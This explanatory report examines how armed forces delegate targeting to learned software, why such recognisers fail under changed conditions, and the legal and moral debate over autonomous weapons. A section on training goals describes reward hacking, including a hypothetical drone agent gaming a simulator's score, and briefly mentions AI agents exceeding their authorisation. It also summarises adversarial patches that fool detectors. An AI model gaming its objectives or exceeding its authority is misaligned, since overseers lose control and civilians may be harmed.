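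Helsing (2024) described Centaur as software for both existing aircraft and future uncrewed "wingmen". In September 2025 it presented a design for an uncrewed combat jet, the CA-1 Europa, that Centaur would fly. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents, in *Helsing Unveils AI-Controlled Autonomous Combat Drone CA-1 Europa* (2025), classed the plan as a hazard because it could plausibly lead to lethal force without direct human control. This classification is a judgement about risk and does not establish that Helsing will let Centaur choose targets.

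Moving an agent from the Gripen to an uncrewed jet changes the delegation even if the software stays the same. There is no safety pilot on board to take the controls, so people can revoke the delegation only by radio and otherwise depend on limits engineers have built in. Centaur's cue to fire would have to go either to a human elsewhere or directly to the missile.

Helsing's design could also make it harder to say which functions the software performs. The company says it takes an "end-to-end approach", which in machine learning usually means training one model to go from input to output without separately engineered steps. In a system with separate parts, an armed force can let learned software do the flying and leave target selection to a person. If one network does both, engineers may have to build in a step for a person to select the target.

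The American plans are larger, but they also still depend on decisions about use. In 2024 the US Air Force expected to field more than a thousand uncrewed jets over the next decade, and the X-62A flights were meant to inform their development. Aerospace America reports that in 2025 students at the Test Pilot School and engineers from the arms company Lockheed Martin trained agents to dodge missiles and then flew them on the X-62A. Lockheed Martin says the training took hours and covered billions of simulated missions, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). Missile evasion is defensive and involves no choice of target. According to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI*, operational use would depend on future policy, safety and certification rules.

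### Ukrainian drones that lose their radio link

The most common delegation in combat is much smaller. Many Ukrainian attack drones have a "target lock". El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes it, based on an interview with Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment. The operator spots and marks a target in the video, and software follows it from one camera image to the next, correcting the drone's course. If Russian jamming cuts the link, the drone continues to the target by itself.

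The operator chooses the target here. The drone's guidance can be a pre-programmed routine or a more advanced system that uses AI, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's account of the same interview, so what the drone has learned varies. Some developers have retrained publicly available AI models on combat footage and other battlefield data.

Target-lock software takes over for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Breaking Defense (2025). At an assumed speed of 25 metres per second, this takes 4 to 40 seconds. Target lock is most useful when the link to the operator is lost, but the operator then cannot call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

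The reason for using autonomous navigation is that it helps more drones hit their targets. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* quotes an estimate by Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, that it raises the share that do so from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. If that is right, a unit that once used five to ten drones for each hit now needs fewer than two. Yet Bondar could identify only about 10,000 drones with AI guidance among the nearly 2 million that Ukraine ordered in 2024, or roughly 0.5 percent. The real number may have been higher, since she counted only drones that definitely used it.

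The table sets the cases in use beside the invented loitering munition.

| Case | Functions the software performs | Limits | Can a human revoke it? | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, 2023 | Flying and dogfight manoeuvres | Test flights against one assigned opponent | Yes, pilots on board | Retraining between versions |
| Gripen E, 2025 | Manoeuvres and a cue to fire | Test flights against an assigned opponent | Yes, pilot on board | Retraining after the flights |
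| Ukrainian target lock | Tracking and final approach | One marked target, the last 100–1,000 metres | Not after the link fails | Retraining by developers, in some models |
| Loitering munition | Search, identification, selection and strike | Radar vehicles, 100 square kilometres, 40 minutes | Only with a working radio link | None during the flight |

### How delegation grows one function at a time

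An armed force can get from target lock to something like the loitering munition without deciding to hand over a whole weapon. Ukraine already adds autonomy to its drones in pieces. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, a speaker explains that engineers attach a module, sometimes just a camera and a chip, to a standard drone to give it autonomous navigation or target recognition. Ukraine is starting to do the same with ground vehicles. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reported on 2 December that a Ukrainian brigade had tried an AI navigation system on one in combat. The soldiers delegated navigation, although the headline calls this the world's first "AI-controlled" mission of its kind.

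An army can end up with an autonomous weapon through a series of changes that each fix a real problem. Suppose it starts with drones that pilots steer all the way to the target. Jamming brings many of them down, so the army adds target lock. Then a drone loses a marked lorry behind a barn, so engineers add software to find the lorry again. Pilots miss camouflaged vehicles, so the next version draws a box around anything that resembles one. Finally, drones start losing their links before the pilot has marked anything, so the army lets them search the area by themselves rather than crash, which makes them autonomous weapons.

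Control over target selection may have started to shift earlier, at the barn. When a lorry comes out on the other side, the software has to match it to the one the pilot marked. If any lorry that looks similar enough counts as a match, the pilot has in effect chosen a class of targets instead of a particular vehicle. An engineer could make that change by lowering a similarity threshold, which might look like a routine improvement in tracking.

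Jamming is one of three pressures behind such changes. War on the Rocks quotes Michael Horowitz, an expert on military autonomy, as saying that the war in Ukraine has shown the "necessity" of AI-enabled weapons where an enemy can disrupt remote control. Speed is another pressure. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that direct human control cancels the advantage of systems bought to act faster than an opponent. They deliberately seek more delegation, with commanders setting a mission's intent and machines making local decisions.

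The number of drones adds a third pressure. Ukraine has a smaller army than Russia and, according to UNIAN, sees autonomy as a way to reduce the decisions each operator makes and perhaps let one person run many drones. A pilot who cannot steer ten drones by hand can still launch ten that steer themselves, but then has ten video feeds to watch. Delegating the flying therefore makes it harder for the pilot to keep choosing the targets, which creates a reason to let software choose them too.

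None of this makes a full handover inevitable, because somebody has to write the search function and permit its use, and an army can refuse. Zhluktenko said in August 2026, after years of heavy jamming, that the systems then on the battlefield still largely kept a human in the loop. Armies also have selfish reasons for caution. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error during a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could turn a drone into a threat to its own side or to civilians. The gradual route is most dangerous when officials review each upgrade in isolation, because they can approve tracking, recognition and search as separate aids to the pilot without considering their combined effect. Reviewers could avoid this by asking the four questions about the whole weapon after every change.

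### Whether a full handover has already happened

Hepworth and colleagues write that anyone would struggle to name a fully autonomous weapon that a military has successfully deployed, and that fears about such weapons rest mainly on theories of what they might do.

Research on Ukraine gives them some support. According to Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Bondar said in 2025 that "killer robots" were not deployed there, "at least not yet". CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* likewise reports that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage targets independently. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* adds that drones with machine learning still need an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

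Other reports suggest that some weapons, such as the Russian V2U, have gone further. Just Security also discusses the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that a 2021 report by a United Nations panel of experts linked to fighting in Libya. The panel said the drone could attack without a data link to its operator, but did not show that it had killed anyone that way. In Ukraine, the expert quoted by UNN describes a drone that an operator guides to an area. If contact then fails, the drone searches for and identifies the target by itself. Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe, ran a headline about drones that find and hit "without an operator", but the soldier quoted in the article describes software that spots a target a kilometre away and marks it with a square. An operator could still approve the strike then.

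Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025 is harder to classify. Ukraine used lorries to smuggle drones close to Russian airbases and says that the drones hit 41 aircraft. According to UNIAN, Ukraine said that some drones lost their signal, used AI to continue along a planned route, and armed their warheads automatically when they detected targets. People had chosen the bases and the routes, but the software selected the targets if a drone could strike any bomber it recognised rather than one that people had assigned to it.

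Much of the dispute is about what "fully autonomous" means. Hepworth and colleagues note that no accepted benchmark exists for the term, and they cite the American definition of an autonomous weapon. The Harpy, a decades-old Israeli weapon that hunts radars, appears to meet that definition. Excluding it would take a stricter definition, for instance one that requires a weapon to work in varied surroundings or handle every stage of an attack. The Harpy also homes on a radio signal, so while it shows that a state has delegated the critical functions, it doesn't show that a state has delegated them to a learning algorithm.

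Whether the V2U counts as an autonomous weapon also depends on the definition. If capability is enough, as in the CCW characterisation, accurate reports of what its software can do would settle the matter. If a weapon counts only when a force uses it without an operator's approval, classifying the V2U requires knowing how Russian crews flew it. The same problem arises with American weapons. Just Security reads the Pentagon's directive as not currently authorising offensive fully autonomous weapons, but notes that the Pentagon has never directly said that it deploys none.

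Even with clearer terms, investigators would still have to establish what happened in each attack. If they recover a drone, they may be able to determine what its software could do, but they also need to know whether an operator marked the target and whether the link was working at the time. Public information does not always show how far humans were involved in a particular attack, according to Anews. On the available evidence, states have used weapons with rule-based target selection for decades. Learned software may also have selected targets in combat. The V2U is the strongest candidate, but no public record of a particular strike confirms that it did so.

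## Why learned weapon behaviour is hard to predict and test

Even if investigators confirmed that a V2U had picked its own target, they could not infer from one strike how often such a weapon picks correctly. An armed force needs to know that rate before launch, and it is hard to estimate for learned software.

### Unpredictable, opaque or still learning

The ICRC distinguishes two easily confused complaints about machine learning: that nobody can reliably predict what the software will do, and that nobody can explain what it has done.

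The loitering munition's recogniser is both unpredictable and opaque. Its parameters stay fixed during the flight, so unless the program contains a random step, the same image always produces the same score, and an engineer with a copy could compute that score in advance. The recogniser is still unpredictable because the engineer doesn't know which images the camera will record over the wood, or how much a shadow or a branch will change the score. It is opaque because, after the munition has dived at a lorry that scored 0.93, the engineer can reread every parameter and still not know whether the lorry's crane or the road under it produced that score.

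Unpredictability and opacity can occur separately. A ship's crew can read a hand-coded rule for firing at fast objects but can't foresee every aircraft that will satisfy it. A recogniser that has sorted a million images from one camera over one desert may be statistically very predictable there, even though nobody can explain any single score. A commander deciding whether to launch mostly needs predictability. Opacity is more of a problem for engineers looking for a fault and for testers who want to know whether a good result came from the right features.

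The ICRC warns that these problems get worse if a system keeps learning after deployment. Suppose a fleet of reusable drones adjusted its parameters after every mission and counted each strike as a correct identification. One strike on a lorry would raise the target scores given to similar lorries, and earlier tests would have been run on parameters the drones no longer use. Keeping the parameters fixed after deployment avoids this, but the system can still fail in a new place.

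### Images unlike the training images

Training fits an image-recognition system to the images its developers have, and military developers often lack the images they need. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* points out that it is easier to photograph pedestrians from many angles than Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles.

That article is the source of a much-repeated story, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) carried in its December news digest. Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of experimental target-recognition software. The software first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle, then from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson said the software was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on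 the new data, while its confidence was 90 percent, and he blamed the training data.

Air Force Times slightly overstates the result when it writes that the software scored 25 percent "in real conditions", because Simpson was describing a test, not combat. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it is unclear which change lowered the accuracy. Simpson's account also omits the number of images and the accuracy under the original conditions. It is decent evidence that accuracy can collapse in this way, but not a good basis for estimating how often that happens.

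Later studies are much better documented. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) at China's National University of Defense Technology used a drone-mounted imaging radar to record 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. They then tested how well ten methods could identify the vehicle type. Random guessing would be right 2.5 percent of the time.

| What changed between training and test | Best accuracy among the ten methods |
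|---|---|
| Nothing of substance | 96% |
| The radar's frequency band | 89% |
| The downward angle, from 15 degrees to 30, 45 and 60 | 43% |
| The scene, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 34% |
| The side of the vehicle facing the radar | 29% |

The changed tests also left the methods with fewer training images, which probably explains some of the loss. It can't explain most of it, because the methods lost only 7 points in the test with a new frequency band, which had a similarly small training set. In the scene test, trees and buildings hide parts of vehicles, so those images may be harder for human analysts too.

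*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), a single-author preprint, used the same images to measure how accuracy falls as the angle from the training images grows. With the amount of training data held constant, average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees.

Shaya also tested a case closer to an armed force's real situation, in which its library of reference images is good for most vehicles and patchy for a few. The recogniser trained on 30 vehicle types from both a low and a steep angle, and on 10 others from the low angle only. When tested from the steep angle, it identified those 10 types correctly 9 percent of the time, which was worse than the 22 percent it scored after training with no steep-angle images at all. It mislabelled about nine in ten of these images as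 one of the 30 well-covered types, apparently because it had learned to associate the steep angle with those types.

Shaya calls these errors confident, though the published results include only the labels, not the scores. Either way, a recogniser of this kind cannot label an object "unknown". An army probably has plenty of images of its own vehicles but few of an enemy's newest radar, so it should expect such errors for the objects it most wants to find.

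### Accidental cues

A recogniser can also do well in a test for the wrong reason. Much of the research on radar images relies on MSTAR, an American collection from the 1990s that shows ten types of military vehicle. Modern networks classify about 99 percent of its images correctly. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the thin frame of ground remaining. The network still named the missing vehicle correctly 73 percent of the time, whereas guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

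So the ground around a vehicle reveals which vehicle it is, but this doesn't prove that a network trained on whole images uses the ground. An older experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya cites, tested that more directly. When they blanked out the surroundings in images given to a trained network, its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent. Some of that drop may have occurred because the network hadn't been trained on blanked images.

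The change of scene in the Chinese images provides better evidence. A network trained on whole images got 97 percent right in familiar scenes and 23 percent in new ones. A network given only the vehicle got 31 percent right in the new scenes, so the background had lowered the first network's accuracy there. But 31 percent is still very poor, and most of the failure in new scenes remains unexplained by accidental cues. Shaya also tried a model already trained on about 180,000 radar images, and it was better than the ordinary network at naming vehicles that weren't in the images.

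If most of the loitering munition's training photographs of radar vehicles showed them on dirt tracks, the recogniser could learn to rely on the track rather than the vehicle. It would still score very well on test photographs from the same set, and the army would discover the fault only when the recogniser mistook a lorry on a dirt track for a radar vehicle.

### Deception by an enemy

Weather and terrain can cause a recogniser to make errors, and an enemy will also try to cause them. Armies have long used camouflage and decoys. A newer possibility with learned recognisers is for an opponent to compute and print a pattern that lowers the software's score for an object while leaving the object obvious to a person.

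Patterns designed to fool detection software work much better on a computer than outdoors. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, designed patterns against software that finds cars from above. When they pasted the best one digitally into images, it cut the software's confidence that a car was present by an average of 86 percent. They then printed patterns and filmed three real cars from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. Confidence fell by about 80 percent in some conditions but only about 25 percent in others. The experiment favoured the attacker, who knew everything about the software, and the software was an old design.

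Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, found no detectable effect in their outdoor test. The test was too small to rule out the 12.1 percent success rate they had found in simulation, since its results were compatible with any rate up to 13.3 percent. They also cite earlier work that found such attacks much harder in practice than the literature had suggested. For now, adversarial patterns appear to be a real but unreliable threat.

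Ordinary concealment may matter more. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

Keeping a model secret offers some protection against computed patterns, but not if its developers started from a public model, as some Ukrainian developers do. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, pointed out that an enemy can download the public model and search it for weaknesses. Adapting the model to military images changes only a small part of it, so many of the weaknesses are likely to remain. They also warned that a force using one model everywhere creates a single point of failure. A trick that fools one copy of a recogniser may fool every copy, though it would probably not fool every member of a group of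 human lookouts.

### Training goals met in unintended ways

The fourth mechanism mainly affects software that learns by trial and error. Training rewards the software for achieving a high score, which is only a stand-in for what the developers want. The ICRC notes that some systems arrive at "unforeseen solutions" to a task.

The X-62A is a mild military example. Until its engineers added the rule against overloading the airframe, the score did not discourage manoeuvres that would destroy a real jet.

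In a hypothetical case, developers want drones that destroy radars, and their simulator awards 10 points whenever a radar stops transmitting. Simulated radar crews switch off their radars when they notice a drone, so an agent could earn points by making itself noticeable without attacking anything. The developers would catch this quickly because the drones would return with their warheads unused. They would have more trouble catching an agent that had learned to attack whichever vehicles the simulator most readily counted as radars.

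There is little public evidence of this fault in weapons, and it deserves less weight than the other three faults. Outside the military, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had gone beyond what they were authorised to do.

### How many nominations are right

Even an honest accuracy figure can mislead, because the share of correct strikes depends on how rare the targets are. As an illustration, take an area with 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. A recogniser detects 95 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 5 percent of everything else:

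- Correct nominations: 95 percent of 100, or 95.
- False alarms: 5 percent of 9,900, or 495.
- Share of nominations that are right: 95 out of 590, or 16 percent.

A vendor could truthfully describe this recogniser as 95 percent accurate. If it supports human analysts, they have 590 flagged objects to check. If it steers a loitering munition that dives at the first object it flags, and objects appear in random order, the munition has a 16 percent chance of attacking a real target.

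The invented munition's recogniser is better than that. In a test set where one in five vehicles was a radar vehicle, a threshold of 0.90 led it to detect 90 percent of the radar vehicles and flag 1 percent of the others, so 96 percent of its nominations were correct. With 100 radar vehicles among 10,000 vehicles, the same rates would produce 90 correct nominations and 99 false alarms.

Raising the threshold to 0.98 gives an estimated 70 correct nominations and about 12 false alarms, but the false-alarm rate is based on a single mistake among 800 vehicles. A 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate extends to about 0.7 percent, which would mean around 69 false alarms.

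### How many tests are enough

Ruling out rare failures takes many trials. Suppose an army wants to show with 95 percent confidence that a recogniser fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of completing *n* independent trials without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent at about 3,000 trials. The army therefore needs about 3,000 trials if none fail, or about 4,700 if one does.

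Three thousand images are hard to collect because the trials have to be independent. Woo and Lee's outdoor test produced 7,351 video frames, but from only three cars, and a recogniser that gets one of the cars wrong will tend to get it wrong in hundreds of consecutive frames.

The result also holds only for conditions like those in the test. If the army wants the same assurance for each combination of five terrains, four kinds of weather and three viewing angles, it needs 60 sets of trials, or 180,000 trials in all. Those combinations still leave out other conditions. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the research on radar images, also calls for recognisers that can cope with unfamiliar target types, jamming and deliberate manipulation. No fixed number of trials covers an enemy who changes tactics after seeing the weapon. Retraining the system requires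 more trials.

Testing on real vehicles is slow and expensive. Liu and colleagues needed nearly two years to cover 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. Simulated images are cheaper, but the army then has to show that success in simulation carries over to real vehicles.

Finding out why a recogniser fails is also slow. According to Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, testers still search misclassified images for patterns by hand. Their team at TNO, a Dutch research institute, tried using a model that handles both images and text to sort the errors. The model found errors that the researchers had planted in civilian images. On military images, it grouped the errors by surroundings, but the descriptions of the groups overlapped.

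### The case for the machine

None of this shows that a human would do better, because the published tests mostly compare software with a perfect score or with its own results under easier conditions. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Shaya had human analysts label the same images.

People make terrible mistakes too. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials say it killed at least 168 people. Air Force Times reports that former military officials blamed humans for leaving outdated information in the data that fed the Pentagon's Maven targeting system. The Pentagon had not given an official explanation when the article appeared. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts want more automation because of such mistakes.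 Software could compare every target with public maps and flag a school for a person to check.

Fear adds to human error. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts how an American Patriot air-defence crew shot down a British Tornado jet during the Iraq war, killing both people aboard. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the crew fired because they thought it was about to hit their outpost. The case also shows that automatic classification can fail, but an uncrewed weapon has no crew to save and can wait for a better look.

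Machines have other possible advantages. A recogniser doesn't get tired after hours of watching video, and it can use radar or infrared data that a person finds hard to read. Developers can also run one frozen version through thousands of trials, far more than a soldier would complete, and send a correction to every copy. Learned software will quite plausibly identify some military objects more accurately than soldiers do, and it may already do so for easy objects in familiar conditions.

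In the only direct comparison in these sources, human analysts did better than Maven. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, that put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at about 60 percent and the analysts' at 84 percent. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The article gives no figure for the analysts in those conditions, and the data are too old to describe the current software. The analysts were still wrong about one time in six, so a machine could outperform them without being perfect.

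Defenders can also argue that an army doesn't need software that works everywhere. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air Force general Luke Cropsey says that with narrow uses, operators still have a good idea of what the results should look like and can check them. That helps with decision support if the operators don't simply trust the machine, but it doesn't help with a munition that strikes without approval.

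For such a munition, limits set in advance have to prevent errors, and they can greatly reduce false alarms. If the recogniser that was right 16 percent of the time is confined to an area with the same 100 targets but only 200 other objects, it still nominates 95 real targets but raises only 10 false alarms, so 90 percent of its nominations are right. The software is unchanged, and the improvement comes entirely from the army no longer using it where 99 percent of the objects are not targets.

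Shaya proposes another limit that is easy to apply. The sensor's angle is always known, so the system can pass an image to an analyst whenever the library has no images of a possible vehicle type from a similar angle. Matviyuk also sees limits to autonomous targeting. He thinks it suits large offensives against targets that aren't camouflaged, and his company leaves the final decision on each strike to an operator.

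This is a good argument for some weapons in some places, such as missile defence on the open sea. It is weaker for the loitering munition, because the officer must correctly judge what will be in the search area for the next 40 minutes. If a column of refugees came along the road in that time, the false alarms would return.

### Evidence for choosing between a human and a machine

Testers should compare a learned system with whatever the armed force would otherwise use. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, expect Air Force users to judge AI against performance before it was introduced. For the radar vehicle, the army could give the same images and time limit to human crews, the recogniser, and crews assisted by the recogniser. The images should come from places not used in training and contain a realistic share of civilian vehicles. A separate team should have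 time to study the software and then try to fool all three.

The army would need to run a large test and count missed radars and wrong strikes separately. Suppose human crews wrongly flag 16 of 800 civilian vehicles and the recogniser wrongly flags 8 of the same 800, with no vehicle in both groups. This would be weak evidence that the recogniser is better, because if the two were equally good, chance alone would split the 24 errors at least that unevenly about 15 percent of the time.

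If the recogniser still performs better in a bigger test, in new terrain and against the team trying to fool it, the army has good reason to prefer it for identifying radar vehicles in those conditions. If it performs better only on images like those it was trained on, the army has a reason to use it only for such images. If assisted crews outperform it, that would favour decision support over an autonomous weapon. Each result would hold only until the software changes or the enemy adapts.

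Such a contest works because someone can check whether the object under the trees is a radar vehicle. Other parts of the decision to attack are harder to test this way. Developers have few labelled images of crews trying to surrender. Two experienced commanders may also look at the same radar with the same houses beside it and disagree about whether the expected harm is excessive, which leaves no agreed answer against which to score the human or the machine.

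## Legal and moral arguments about delegating force to machines

Opponents of autonomous weapons argue that the law leaves some judgments to people, such as whether expected civilian harm is excessive. They also make moral arguments about who answers for a wrongful death and what attackers owe the people they kill. Supporters reply that a machine might comply with the law better than a frightened soldier would.

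### The legal argument for human judgement

The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, finds a requirement of human judgement already implicit in the law of armed conflict. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The rules on attack call for judgements that depend on context.
2. The rules bind people, and people cannot pass their duties under them to a machine.
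3. A person must therefore make these judgements about each attack.
4. An autonomous weapon attacks without a person making them, so using one is unlawful.

Both sides of the debate support the first step. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. Asaro uses the ICRC's guidance to show how much an attacker has to interpret. To count as direct participation, a civilian's act must threaten enough harm, cause that harm directly, and aim to help one side against the other. A camera can record a man carrying a metal tube towards a radar vehicle, but the image may not show whether he is bringing a spare part for it or walking home with a drainpipe.

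Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, accept this step although they oppose a ban. The two lawyers, both at the US Naval War College, give the example of an attack on a command post in which five civilians are expected to die. The attack brings a greater military advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat, so the same five deaths may be acceptable early on but excessive later. They doubt that machines will be able to make such assessments by themselves in the foreseeable future.

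The second step, on which the ICRC bases its human-centred approach, is also widely accepted. According to a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, people can still delegate specific targeting functions to a weapon. Many delegations at the 2019 CCW talks held that only humans can comply with the law of armed conflict, according to a UN (2019) summary. Asaro argues that a commander may delegate the authority to use force to a subordinate but not to a machine, because a machine is not a responsible agent. The commander must then oversee the subordinate.

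Schmitt and Thurnher object to the last step. They argue that people still make every judgement the law requires, only earlier. Programmers and officers decide what the weapon may attack and how much doubt it may tolerate. The most important decision comes when a commander, knowing the weapon's limits and the situation, orders it into battle. If that order is unreasonable, for instance because the weapon is too imprecise to use in a city, the commander has broken the law.

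The US government's position is close to theirs. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US paper for the CCW talks, focuses mainly on whether machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) includes, among the uses of autonomy, striking specific targets that the commander did not know of when activating the weapon. A commander can intend to destroy any radar vehicles in a wood without knowing of a particular one.

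Schmitt and Thurnher also describe how a person could settle part of the proportionality question, the value judgement, in advance. A commander might decide that, in intense fighting, destroying a tank is worth at most one civilian death. The weapon would then estimate the civilian harm from each strike and hold fire if the estimate exceeded that limit. If the situation changed, an operator could adjust the limit by radio.

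### How long the officer's judgement stays valid

But a judgement made at launch can be out of date by the time of the strike. Schmitt and Thurnher concede that the decision to use a weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer it has been since a person last set its parameters. The UN summary also records a view that human judgements must be close in time to an attack to be meaningful.

The officer who launches the loitering munition has to consider what could change across 100 square kilometres in 40 minutes. Some of what the officer knows at launch will remain true, since a military radar stays a military objective and houses don't move. But a square search area of that size is 10 kilometres across, so a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour can cross it in 10 minutes. By the end of the search, every car the officer saw on the roads at launch could have left and others could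 have taken their place. A family on foot could have walked more than 3 kilometres.

The value of the target can also change. Suppose the officer launches the munition to clear the way for an air raid, and headquarters cancels the raid 15 minutes later. Destroying the radar would then bring less advantage, but the munition will keep searching unless somebody can reach it by radio.

Yet delay alone cannot distinguish this weapon from accepted ones. Schmitt and Thurnher mention a cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles, which would take about four hours to fly that far at an assumed 800 kilometres per hour. The missile's commander has approved one target, and analysts can study the buildings around it before launch, whereas the munition's officer has approved a class of targets and doesn't know where any of them is.

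Suppose a radar vehicle could be in any of ten equally likely places. Nine have nobody else nearby, but in the tenth the vehicle is beside a house, and the blast would kill the four civilians inside. At launch, the officer expects an average of 0.4 civilian deaths and might reasonably decide that this is not excessive. A commander who could see the vehicle beside the house would expect four deaths and might refuse. The law judges attackers by what they could reasonably expect with the information they had, so a bad outcome doesn't by itself make the launch unlawful. But the officer has never considered whether four deaths would be excessive, although the strike beside the house is the one that most needed that judgment.

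A pre-set limit on civilian harm wouldn't help with this munition, which can't apply one because its recogniser has no output for a person or a house. The officer can only choose a better place to send it. If a surveillance drone had just found no houses or people in four square kilometres of forest, and the officer restricted the munition to that area for ten minutes, the officer's judgement at launch would be close to the commander's in the attack in the wood.

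The rule of precautions may restrict the munition further. As Schmitt and Thurnher interpret it, an attacker may not use an autonomous weapon that will probably harm more civilians than an available human-controlled one, unless the human-controlled weapon is less likely to succeed or puts its operator at significant risk. Under this interpretation, the rule would often forbid the autonomous munition if the officer also had a piloted drone with a working link and the pilot could safely look at the vehicle before striking. The rule might allow the munition if jamming had grounded the piloted drones.

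The legal argument therefore supports a requirement stricter than a signature on a launch order but weaker than the one Asaro wants. A person's judgement must rest on facts that will probably still hold wherever and whenever the weapon strikes. This counts against long searches over roads and villages, but not against every autonomous weapon. Asaro can reply that the law imposes a duty to deliberate about each use of force, whatever the result. The law can be read that way, but he describes the requirement as implicit and wants a treaty to state it, and until one does, other lawyers can reject his reading.

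This argument applies to all autonomous weapons, including the Harpy, whose crew also launches it without knowing which radar it will hit. Machine learning makes the commander's task harder. Schmitt and Thurnher expect the commander to understand the weapon's limits and the values built into it, but with a trained recogniser the commander has only test results to judge these by.

### The responsibility gap

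Even if an officer judges carefully before launching a munition, it may still kill a lorry driver. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that nobody could fairly be blamed for such a death if the weapon were sufficiently autonomous.

His central case is more extreme than a mistaken lorry. An aircraft under the control of an advanced AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine knows what it is doing and has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war-crimes charge. Sparrow reasons:

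1. A just war requires that someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it, above all for those of civilians.
2. For deaths that an autonomous weapon causes, the candidates are its programmers, the officer who sent it and the machine.
3. None of them can fairly bear the responsibility once the weapon is autonomous enough.
4. It is therefore unethical to use such a weapon.

He defends the first premise as a requirement of minimal respect for the enemy. He argues that killing people without anyone having to answer for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives have a right to know who was responsible and why. Accountability also has a practical purpose, because courts cannot deter war crimes if they can never identify a culprit.

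The table sets Sparrow's reasons for excluding each candidate beside what they would mean for the loitering munition.

| Candidate | Why Sparrow excludes it | The loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | They may have warned of the fault, and they cannot predict or control a system that learns from experience | They fixed its parameters before launch and can answer for careless training or testing |
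| Commanding officer | It is unfair to blame a person for targets that the machine truly chose | The officer chose the area, time, class of target and threshold |
| Machine | Nobody can punish something that cannot suffer | The same reason applies |

In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, adds other candidates for responsibility, including the companies that build or sell an autonomous weapon, the subordinates who deploy it and political leaders. He also suggests putting more weight on the responsibility of states. For the munition, one could also name the official who accepted a test with 8 false alarms among 800 vehicles.

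Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow in a similar way, arguing that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. Armies already divide responsibility between those who give orders, those who plan and those who carry out the plans. But dividing responsibility can leave no one responsible. If the developers trained the recogniser competently, the official applied the agreed standard and the officer chose a quiet area, each can truthfully say they did their job. The ICRC described this danger to CCW delegates as a "diffusion of moral responsibility".

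Command responsibility in the strict legal sense does not solve the problem either. Heyns explains that it makes commanders liable when they knew or should have known that a subordinate planned a crime and they failed to prevent or punish it, but a recogniser doesn't plan crimes. It makes more sense to hold the officer responsible for their own attack. Someone who fires unguided rockets at a town has to answer for the deaths, even though nobody can steer them after launch.

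Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable, which he compares to long-range artillery. His paper mentions a munition much like the invented one. The US Air Force was then developing the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System to search 33 square miles (about 85 square kilometres) and to identify and destroy targets such as air-defence missile systems by itself. Sparrow concludes that existing autonomous weapons are still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. By his account, the officer would probably be responsible for the loitering munition.

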